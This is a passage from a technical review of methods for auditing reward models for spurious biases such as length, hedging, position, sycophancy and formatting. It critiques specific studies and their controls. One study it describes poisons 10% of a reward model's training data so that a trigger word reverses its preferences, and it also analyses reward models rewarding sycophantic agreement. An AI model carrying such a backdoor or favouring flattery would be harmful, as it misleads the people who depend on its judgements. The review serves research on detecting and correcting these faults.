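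The direction also transferred to RewardBench 2. In 257 cases where removing it changed a model's preferred response, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as expressing more uncertainty than the previously preferred one (3.29 versus 2.40 on a ten-point scale).

For stated confidence, the researchers labelled each correct answer with low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then correlated that label with whether the model had picked the correct answer in the first place. A well-calibrated model would have a high correlation:

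| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the Qwen3 8B model but cut it by more than half for both Llama-based models, which were better calibrated to begin with. Their confidence directions probably carried real information as well as bias. The collapse at α = 1.5 occurred because the edited weight along p is (1 − α) times the original, so a strength of 1.5 reverses the preference at half its original size instead of removing it. The best strength differs between models, and an auditor should choose it on data not used to report the result.

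### Position

A reward model's accuracy should not depend on where the correct option appears in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions A to D was 27.7 points, and removing the direction reduced it to 4.3. The newer models started with less variation and changed less. The Qwen3 0.6B model went from 17.2 to 16.0, and the Llama-based Skywork model from 7.6 to 7.7.

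When the options appeared in a sentence instead, DeBERTa favoured the last one and the newer models generally favoured the first. For the Llama-based Skywork model, accuracy in mathematics differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions, and removing the direction reduced the gap only to 19.1. Fein and colleagues still count position among the biases that projection can correct.

### Effects on other judgements

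Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing all the directions above together lowered it by the same amount. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models did not get meaningfully worse, counting any loss under 5 points as acceptable. That margin is generous because it equals the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The average also includes DeBERTa, which scored 26.4% before any change. Most items require choosing the best of four responses, where guessing would score 25%, so DeBERTa's accuracy had little room to fall. Among the newer models, AllenAI's lost the most accuracy when the length direction was removed, dropping from 79.8% to 77.9%.

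Removing a direction can greatly change the size of the rewards while barely changing accuracy. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy changed by 0.1 points. Fein and colleagues suggest that the gaps narrow because the edit removes spurious influences that had inflated some rewards. The direction could also have contained much of the model's general judgement of quality, with enough left in other directions to preserve the ranking. In either case, developers who use an edited reward model need to rescale its rewards or choose β again.

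### Agreement with the user

For sycophancy, the prompt includes a suggestion such as "I think the answer is Paris", and the test records how often the reward model prefers a response that agrees. The rates below cover only questions that the model gets right without a suggestion:

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
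| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |

In many cases, removing the agreement direction reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the Qwen3 8B model's agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions that it got wrong on its own, its agreement with users who had the right answer fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model got worse on both measures in mathematics, where its agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and its agreement with correct users fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

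Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals in the embedding. But some of the trade-off would occur no matter how the network encoded agreement. When a reward model doesn't know the answer, a correct user's suggestion can help only if the model gives weight to users' suggestions. A model that ignored them would resist wrong users, but it would also go back to its own mistakes when the user was right. Ideally, a model would give less weight to a suggestion only when it has reason to think the suggestion is wrong, and subtracting one fixed direction cannot produce that behaviour. The rise in the AllenAI model is better evidence that the direction itself was poor.

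Changing the training may work better than editing the finished model. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues trained the language model OLMo 3 7B on preference pairs with DPO and added a penalty whenever the preference margin relied on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's improvement on other benchmarks. The approach also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. They measured sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer after a user says it is wrong. This measure counts every change, so it doesn't show whether the model also became less willing to accept a justified correction.

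### The style of particular language models

The last bias is a preference for text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues computed the probability of each of 4,800 responses under ten language models, adjusted for length in bytes. For each model, they subtracted the median for the other nine to separate that model's style from text that is likely under all the models, then correlated the result with the reward.

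Each reward model's correlations had an average absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12, but some were much stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses that were distinctively probable under Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 0.6B had the highest, but its correlation with its own base model was −0.05, so the effect isn't simply a preference for responses that are probable under related models.

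This is weaker evidence of bias than the length test because the responses differ in content. If good answers tend to be distinctively probable under Qwen2.5 7B, a reward model that rewarded only quality would show the same correlation. Rewriting one answer in the styles of several models would distinguish bias from a preference for quality.

### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues classify these biases by how well projection corrects them. They call length, hedging and position low-complexity, and sycophancy and model style high-complexity. They suggest that projection works less well on high-complexity biases because spurious features correlate with quality and with one another, so removing one may shift the reward onto another, as Lamparth and colleagues argue. Because the labels only describe how well this linear correction works, they don't establish exactly how the model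 represents each bias.

An appendix offers separate evidence from iterative null-space projection. The researchers fit a linear classifier to distinguish two groups of hidden states, remove the direction it uses, and fit another classifier to what remains. If one direction holds all the linear information, the second classifier should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The ranges over the five reward models were:

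| Bias | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

This supports the division for length and hedging, which the first classifier detects well and the second mostly cannot. It doesn't separate model style from position, since both start at a moderate level and fall close to chance after one removal. The Qwen3 0.6B model retains more information about length (0.77) than any model does about style.

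The sycophancy test differs from the others because both of its groups contain agreement, one with a wrong user and the other with a correct one. The length test, by comparison, uses long and short responses. A low sycophancy score means that the hidden state doesn't clearly distinguish wrong users from correct ones, which helps explain why projection harms both kinds of agreement. It doesn't show whether agreement and disagreement lie along a single direction. The equivalent of the length test would be a classifier that separates agreement from disagreement.

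### Intervening before the last layer

Projection at the last layer shows what the head relies on but not where the network computes it. Sun and colleagues intervened in earlier layers to reduce the preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one formatted and one plain, and chose ten sparse features that responded strongly and consistently to the difference. Setting these features to zero raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate formatting. Most of the leading candidate features were in layers 1 to 3, although the search covered only layers 0 to 9.

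Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, also found most of their bias-related neurons in early layers. They picked neurons whose activations correlated with five surface features, including length and exclamation marks, and fixed them at their median values. The intervention affected less than 2% of neurons, and it hardly changed the length bias of the larger of their two models. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter response was better, accuracy went from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting a penalty for length raised it to 85.1%. The penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the longer response was better, a loss the neuron method avoided. A correlation with length is evidence that a neuron encodes length but doesn't show that the neuron affects the reward, so many of the chosen neurons may have had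 little influence on it.

Earlier interventions also need to be realistic in size. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), adding a direction to a hidden state had almost no effect on the answers of two language models when the addition was as large as the natural difference between tasks. The answers changed only when the addition was much larger. If an auditor moves a hidden state further than any real response would, the resulting effect may play no part in ordinary scoring.

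Removal in an earlier layer can also be incomplete. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier while erasing, at layer 9, the information about the background that a linear probe could read. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again within two layers. After projecting out a direction in the middle of a reward model, an auditor should fit new probes in later layers before concluding that the information is gone.

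## Telling spurious features from legitimate ones

An intervention can show that a reward model rewards caveats, lists or long answers, but the auditor needs an independent standard of quality to judge whether it should.

Researchers don't agree on that standard. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that very few of the papers it reviews use a formal causal definition. Most call a correlation spurious if it fails on new data or is irrelevant to the task. Others call it spurious if a person wouldn't rely on it or if relying on it does harm. These criteria can conflict. If raters everywhere like a polite tone, a reward for politeness will hold up on new data, even though politeness has no bearing on whether a proof is correct.

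### Changing what should not matter

The usual standard is invariance. The auditor changes a property that should not matter, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the reward moves. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives this idea a formal definition. Let y(a) and y(b) be two versions of a response that differ only because a property has the value a in one and b in the other. The reward is invariant to that property if r(x, y(a)) = r(x, y(b)) for every prompt and response. With a linear head, this means that

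w·(φ(x, y(a)) − φ(x, y(b))) = 0,

so every such edit has to move the embedding perpendicular to w. An average of zero isn't enough, since the property could raise the reward of some responses and lower that of others.

The test is less reliable when the edits change the meaning of the text. *reWordBench* (2025) measures how accuracy changes when researchers transform the inputs of a benchmark, and many models fell below chance on the more adversarial transformations. However, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, acknowledges that some of its more natural transformations may not fully preserve meaning. One converts the text to speech and back, which could easily garble a name or a formula.

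Asking people to compare answers can show whether an edit matters to them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per property. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and technical jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting. By this standard, jargon is a spurious feature, unlike list formatting, which is mostly legitimate.

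By the same standard, the reward models show little bias toward flattery, because they chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was roughly half the time. An auditor who wants a reward model to favour candour therefore can't rely on the majority's preference alone.

### Rewrites that reverse a preference

In May 2026, researchers at ETH Zürich combined invariance tests with sparse autoencoders. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* starts from pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and alters them in ways intended to preserve their meaning:

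- GPT-4o paraphrases both responses at the words to which the reward is most sensitive, for up to 15 rounds or until the preference reverses.
- A program appends a caution to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, as in the example about the Declaration of Independence.
- For a deliberately poisoned reward model, a program inserts a trigger word into the prompt. Poisoned examples, 10% of that model's training data, had taught it to reverse its preferences when the trigger appears.

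Besides the poisoned model, the researchers tested two second-generation Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety. On the harmlessness part of Anthropic HH, a public dialogue dataset, the Llama-based Skywork model ranked 61.9% of the pairs correctly. Paraphrasing reversed 41.0% of those correct preferences, and the appended phrases reversed 36.0%. The trigger reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct preferences.

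A reversal counts as instability only if people would still prefer the original winner. The study relies on instructing GPT-4o to preserve meaning and reports no human ratings of the altered pairs. In one published example, a user describes feeling better when drunk. The better response begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and its paraphrase begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The advice is much the same, but a rater could reasonably dislike the paraphrase's breezier tone.

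The size of a reversal also matters. Paraphrasing stops as soon as the two rewards are level, so many reversed pairs may have almost equal rewards. A model whose reward gap moves from 0.1 to −0.1 has a much smaller fault than one whose gap moves from 5 to −5, but both count as one reversal.

### Unstable features

To find the features involved, the researchers encoded every response token at layer 12 with a sparse autoencoder and averaged each feature's activation over the response. If z_j is that average for feature j, the gap between the two responses is

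d_j = |z_j(chosen) − z_j(rejected)|.

A feature is unstable if the alteration changes its average gap by more than a chosen threshold.

This definition leaves out the reward, so a feature that responds to the word "Warning" can be unstable even if it has no effect on the reward. The absolute value also hides some of the features that matter most. Suppose a feature that raises the reward has an activation of 2 on the chosen response and 0 on the rejected one, and an alteration swaps these values. The feature now raises the reward of the wrong response, but its gap is still 2, so it counts as stable.

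The researchers then trained a small classifier on the gaps to distinguish pairs whose preference had reversed from the unaltered originals. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on raw hidden states. The accuracies on Anthropic HH were:

| Reward model | Paraphrase: raw | Paraphrase: sparse | Added phrases: raw | Added phrases: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.9 | 94.6 | 68.9 | 93.9 |
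| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 56.1 | 94.9 | 77.5 | 94.9 |
| Beaver 7B | 54.1 | 92.1 | 78.8 | 95.5 |
| Poisoned 7B | 51.4 | 92.7 | 73.6 | 98.2 |

For the trigger word, accuracy was 92.7% with sparse features and 54.3% with raw states. This case is the most informative because the researchers knew what had caused the reversals.

For paraphrases, the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting rather than a fault in the reward model. Its training data contained only untouched originals and rewrites that reversed the preference, with no rewrites that left the preference intact as a control. The procedure generated such rewrites whenever it failed to reverse the preference, as it did in 59% of cases for the Llama-based Skywork model, but it then returned the original text instead.

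A test with another rewriter supports this concern. When Claude wrote the paraphrases, accuracy for the same Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. AUROC fell less, from 98.8% to 89.6%, so the classifier still ranked most altered pairs above most originals, and some of the lost accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fit. With new appended phrases, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. The classifier evidently learned something more general than one set of phrases or one rewriter's habits, but it may have learned general signs of rewriting, which would also transfer.

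### A handicap for the raw hidden states

The comparison also gives the sparse features an advantage that may have little to do with the dictionary. The autoencoder sets negative values to zero at every token before the averaging, while the raw baseline averages the hidden states directly. Suppose one direction in the hidden state has the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 over four tokens of one response, and 0 throughout another. Both averages are 0, so the raw baseline can't distinguish the responses. Setting the negative values to zero first gives averages of 0.5 and 0.

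The appendix adds two baselines for the poisoned model, a linear probe and a classifier on principal components. Neither beat chance on paraphrases, so the researchers conclude that the advantage is specific to the sparse basis. But both baselines also start from averaged hidden states. A fairer control would apply a random dictionary of the same size to each token, set the negative values to zero and then average.

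The classifier based on principal components was right only 34.5% of the time on trigger words, far below chance. This could happen if the random split put an original pair in the training set and its altered twin in the test set. The two have nearly identical averages but opposite labels, so a classifier that memorised the original would mislabel the twin. Keeping twins on the same side of the split would remove this source of error.

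The way a probe combines tokens can greatly affect how it compares with baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), probes on sparse features beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the dense baselines could also use all tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends comparisons that fix the model, layer and data split while varying how each method combines tokens.

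### Suppressing the unstable features

If a feature is responsible for the reversals, suppressing it should undo them. The ETH researchers selected the 200 features whose average activation rose most under each alteration and reduced them to almost nothing. On the poisoned model, they compared the results with those for 200 random features:

| Alteration | Reversals corrected: selected features | Reversals corrected: random features | Originals still correct: selected | Originals still correct: random |
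|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Added phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

The trigger result is strong evidence that the selected features carry the backdoor's effect. But the researchers selected those features using examples that contained the trigger, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would first have to find it.

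For paraphrases, the selected features did no better than random ones, probably because many of these pairs have nearly equal rewards, so any disturbance reverses the ranking of some of them. Every altered pair starts out ranked incorrectly and every original correctly, so these reversals appear to repair the altered pairs and damage the originals.

On the Llama-based Skywork model, suppression corrected only 29.5% of the paraphrase reversals and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy from 87.0% to 81.4%. The study has no random control for this model, but accuracy stayed between 80.4% and 81.4% whichever alteration and dataset the researchers used to choose the features. The loss therefore probably comes less from the chosen features than from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which replaces the hidden state in every version of the method. Adding the reconstruction error back would test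 this.

The researchers also trained a correction that reads all the sparse features and adds a learned amount to the reward. For the same Skywork model, it corrected 81.3% of the reversals caused by added phrases but only 20.5% of those caused by paraphrases, and it hardly changed benchmark accuracy. Because the correction learns its own weights, it can repair a preference without revealing which features the original reward depended on.

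### Formatting that helps the reader

When Sun and colleagues suppressed formatting features with SteerRM, in March 2026, they made a narrower assumption, that Markdown is irrelevant to quality. Besides the hard split of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate formatting, they tested an easy split, where the better answer has it, and a normal split, where the formatting is equal. A model that ignored formatting should be about equally accurate on all three:

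| Reward models and features suppressed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, none | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Average of six models, each model's own features | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Tulu, none | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu, its own features | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Tulu, features chosen on a Skywork model | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

On average, the method closed about 30% of the gap between the easy and hard splits. Sun and colleagues attribute the 5.1-point loss on easy pairs to the removal of a shortcut. But formatting can make an answer better. Headings and lists help people navigate long instructions, and a code block shows where a program begins and ends. Bharadwaj and colleagues also collected judgements suggesting that people often prefer structured answers. An auditor who accepts that preference would attribute part of the loss on easy pairs to the removal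 of a legitimate feature.

The suppression went too far in Tulu, a reward model from AllenAI. Suppressing features chosen on a Skywork model made Tulu more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, so its preference for formatting had become a preference against it. Accuracy on normal pairs, where formatting can't help either answer, fell by 10.4 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu used the same features to judge clarity or structure. One feature they list responds to headings and code blocks but appears mostly in software documentation, so suppressing it may also remove information about content.

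One argument for needing a sparse dictionary is that a simpler method, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states, reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But this method subtracts the difference at every layer in the chosen range. Each layer passes its hidden state to the next, so much of the same difference is subtracted repeatedly. On the Skywork model, accuracy became 20.8% on easy pairs and 81.5% on hard ones, which is what one would expect from a correction that is much too strong. Subtracting the difference once, at a strength chosen on separate data, would be a fairer comparison.

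Shinoda and colleagues also use a list of biases fixed in advance, which includes bold text and the number of paragraphs. A fixed list makes the auditor's standard easy to inspect and dispute, but it can't reveal a bias that nobody thought to include.

### Completeness mistaken for good reasoning

Whether a feature is legitimate or misleading can depend on how it is described. The supposed features of good reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026) are an example. High-reward and low-reward solutions formed clean clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79, when the researchers used only the features that best distinguished the two groups. With all the features in the dictionary, the score was 0.005.

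The researchers then checked whether simpler properties could explain the difference. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. All the high-reward solutions properly closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only length and these two cues reached an AUROC of 0.70, and one that counted words and phrases reached 0.84. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all.

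These controls show that the features don't necessarily represent reasoning quality. They give weaker support to the researchers' conclusion that completeness explains most of the difference. Removing the phrases that mark a final answer hardly affected the word-based classifier, which still reached 0.83, so other vocabulary also distinguished the groups. The 0.70 figure is also uncertain, with a reported spread of 0.20.

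A feature that tracks whether a solution is complete may be legitimate, because unfinished solutions deserve lower scores. But it would be a mistake to name the feature "sound reasoning" and assume that the model can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. To test whether it can, an auditor needs pairs of finished solutions of similar length, both with boxed answers, in which only one argument is valid.

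### Separating features during training

All these methods depend on someone's choice of edits, labels or controls. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to avoid naming the spurious properties. Their reward model, CausalRM, which they presented in January 2026, splits the last hidden state h into a "causal" vector c with 128 coordinates and a "non-causal" vector n with 512. The reward is a linear function of c alone. Training minimises

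L = L_pref + λ_1 K_c + λ_2 K_n + λ_3 L_rec − λ_4 L_adv.

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward computed from c. K_c and K_n penalise the amount of information in c and n, and L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from c and n together. L_adv is the loss of a second head, the adversary, which predicts the preferred response from n. Training adjusts the adversary to lower this loss and the rest of the network to raise it, so that n loses any information about preferences.

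Under this objective, a feature counts as legitimate if it helps predict the label. Spurious features cause trouble because they also help predict it. If chosen answers tend to be longer, L_pref trains c to encode length, and the adversary removes it from n. Only the information penalty on c counteracts this, and it applies equally to legitimate features.

CausalRM nevertheless did well on a planted bias. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. If the additions were independent, a model that looked only for the phrase would get 80% of the training pairs right, counting ties as coin flips. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both kinds of response, training on the biased data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. Removing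 the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy on this test by a further 3.3 points. The objective doesn't explain why the model ignored such a useful cue, so it would be risky to assume it will ignore others.

CausalRM's rewards also varied little with length. When the researchers grouped correct mathematics solutions by length, the groups' average rewards had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods designed to remove length bias. But the groups contain different problems, so this doesn't show how lengthening a given solution would change its reward. Another test edited the solutions directly, replacing correct final answers with wrong ones. This lowered CausalRM's reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model, so CausalRM isn't simply less sensitive to everything.

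Yang and colleagues prove that c can recover the legitimate features, up to an invertible transformation, under certain conditions. The data must come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and c must have the same distribution in all of them. Training uses no environment labels, and the loss doesn't force c to have the same distribution across environments. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee what the vectors CausalRM learned contain. An auditor should fit probes for length and tone to both vectors and repeat the edits on single responses before accepting the names "causal" and "non-causal".

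### Length as a hard case

Length is the bias researchers most often try to remove, but it is also partly a sign of quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of a response into desirability (properties such as correctness and consistency) and information mass (the amount of information the response contains). It estimates information mass by conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

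In one set of experiments, GPT-4 compared answers with its own ordinary ones. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary answers, and concise answers won less often. But answers won less than half the time when they were lengthened by repeating the same text three times or adding broad, unrelated details. This suggests that GPT-4 rewarded length mainly when the extra text added relevant information. Because GPT-4 was the judge, the experiments don't establish how much detail people want.

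A direction built from ordinary long and short answers mixes information with padding. Suppose a reward model gives 0.4 for each useful point and 0.002 for each word, and that long answers average three more useful points and 100 more words than short ones. The average reward gap is then 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Removing the direction between the two groups eliminates the whole gap, although only 0.2 of it comes from length.

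Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that correcting for length can do harm. Balancing response lengths in the training data, or giving length its own reward head, weakened the correlation between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

Fein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring only that length make no difference when correctness is fixed, which is easier to check in mathematics than in open-ended advice. For the question about combining two medicines, an auditor could make three separate edits to one answer: repeat a sentence, add a true but irrelevant fact about the medicines' history, and add a warning about a dangerous dose. If the model gives a higher reward for the repetition or the history, it is biased towards length. It should give a higher reward for the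 warning, even though the warning also makes the answer longer.

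## Tracing a value to the preference data or the base model

When a reward model relies on a spurious feature such as length, the remedy depends on where that reliance came from. If annotators tended to choose padded answers, developers can relabel or replace those comparisons. If the reward model inherited the preference from the language model it was built on, cleaner labels may not remove it, and developers may need many more comparisons or a different base model.

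If a feature already has a name, the auditor can start by counting how often it appears in chosen and rejected responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, which was used to train all four of their reward models, and found imbalances that a model could learn as shortcuts.

### Finding the preferences in a dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, turn a preference dataset into a list of named features without choosing them in advance. They released the method in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It has three steps:

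1. A general text-embedding model from OpenAI embeds both responses in each pair, and a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features of the differences. About four are active per pair, and a feature's sign shows which response has more of it.
2. GPT-5 names each feature after reading five pairs with large values. A smaller model then applies the name to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
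3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning when the difference in word count is held fixed.

The autoencoder here does not use a reward model's hidden states, unlike the autoencoders used to list rewarded features. The names for its sparse features were also more reliable than the names for principal components. On average, 19.6 of the 32 sparse features passed the test in step 2, compared with 4.9 of 32 components.

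The first two steps find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways in which paired responses differ, without using the labels. The third step finds expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response won. If a property never varies within a pair, annotators can't express a preference about it, and training with fixed embeddings leaves the corresponding part of w unchanged. Any weight on that property must then come from the reward model's initialization.

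The responses in PRISM and Community Alignment differ in different ways because they were generated differently. Both datasets instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 language models, and these responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment asked one language model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment.

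### How much of the labels the features explain

The researchers studied seven datasets: the five in the table below, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train AllenAI's Tulu 3. To find out how predictable the labels were, they also trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on each of the five. The table gives each predictor's AUROC and the share of the reward model's advantage over guessing (0.5) that the sparse features achieved:

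| Dataset | Sparse features | Full text embeddings | Reward model | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic HH | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, or 84% compared with the full embeddings. On Anthropic HH, most of the missing information was already absent from the text embeddings before the autoencoder simplified them. So if an auditor finds a direction in a reward model trained on that dataset and no feature on the list matches it, the auditor still can't rule out the data as its source.

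Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. Their list therefore also can't show how much annotators valued correctness over presentation on those questions.

### Datasets that disagree

Some preferences reverse between datasets. On Reddit, informal language raised a comment's predicted win rate by 7 percentage points and a joke in place of advice raised it by 3, while annotators for Anthropic HH and PRISM disliked both. The Reddit labels come from votes on comments that people wrote for an audience, so the reversal may be due to the setting as much as to differences between the voters and the annotators.

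The datasets conflict more seriously over refusals. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature there. In most of the strongest examples, one response refused a harmful request that the other fulfilled. On Anthropic HH, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. A reward model trained on both datasets gets contradictory evidence about refusing such requests, and its reward for refusing may depend on how many pairs came from each.

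Even a large effect can have a misleading name. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging from the examples, annotators probably disliked irrelevant advice rather than sustainability itself. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one response began with the environmental case for renting clothes. A reward model trained on these preferences could still learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it. An auditor can test for this by scoring answers with and without environmental advice on prompts where it is relevant.

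Averages can also hide disagreement between annotators. In the same dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A scalar reward direction learned from everyone's labels would mostly reflect the majority's preference.

### Relabelling and influence

The regression shows that a feature predicts the labels, but it doesn't show that a reward model learned the feature from them. To test whether one did, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers report this gain of 37 percentage points as 37%. Accuracy on the other parts stayed within the original model's margin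 of error.

The model's starting score was far below chance and relabelling changed it substantially, which is good evidence that the LMArena labels caused much of the model's preference for unsafe answers. The new model still got more than half of the safety items wrong. An auditor should also test the new model on harmless prompts, because the reversed labels reward refusing and it could have learned to refuse too often.

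Influence functions estimate the effect of a single pair without retraining. They approximate how a quantity f would change if training gave pair i slightly more weight:

influence of pair i on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_i,

where L_i is the loss on the pair and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. For a linear head on fixed embeddings, an auditor can choose f = w·δ, the effect of an edit on the reward. Since ∇L_i = −(1 − σ(w·z_i)) z_i, the influence is

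(1 − σ(w·z_i)) δᵀH⁻¹z_i.

In the medicine example, let w = (0.8, 0.6), let δ = (0, 1) represent one added unit of length, and, for simplicity, let H be the identity matrix. The pair in which the longer answer has the caveat contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.12, so it pushes the reward for length up. The pair in which the shorter answer has the caveat contributes 0.38 × (−0.5) = −0.19. If the loss has no penalty on large weights, these influences don't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the embedding, because H changes with them.

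In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a reward model whose underlying network had also changed in training. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic HH and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses or, in a second experiment, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. To find the altered pairs, they measured each pair's influence on the loss over a separate set in which the better response was concise or not sycophantic. This identified the reversed labels better than several other methods, including asking GPT-4o. People judged 47 of 100 pairs it flagged in the unaltered dataset to be mislabelled. An auditor would also need people to judge randomly chosen pairs for comparison, since annotators often disagree about ordinary pairs. The method requires a validation set designed around a suspected bias, so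 it works best after another method has found one.

### Which features preference training uses

Preference labels can correlate with both style and substance, and training may rely more on one than the other. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied this by freezing two of Google's open Gemma 2 language models and training an adapter that strengthens or weakens sparse features at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback pairs using SimPO, which is related to DPO but needs no reference model.

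A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features concern Markdown, lists and punctuation, while alignment features concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the loss:

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
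| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

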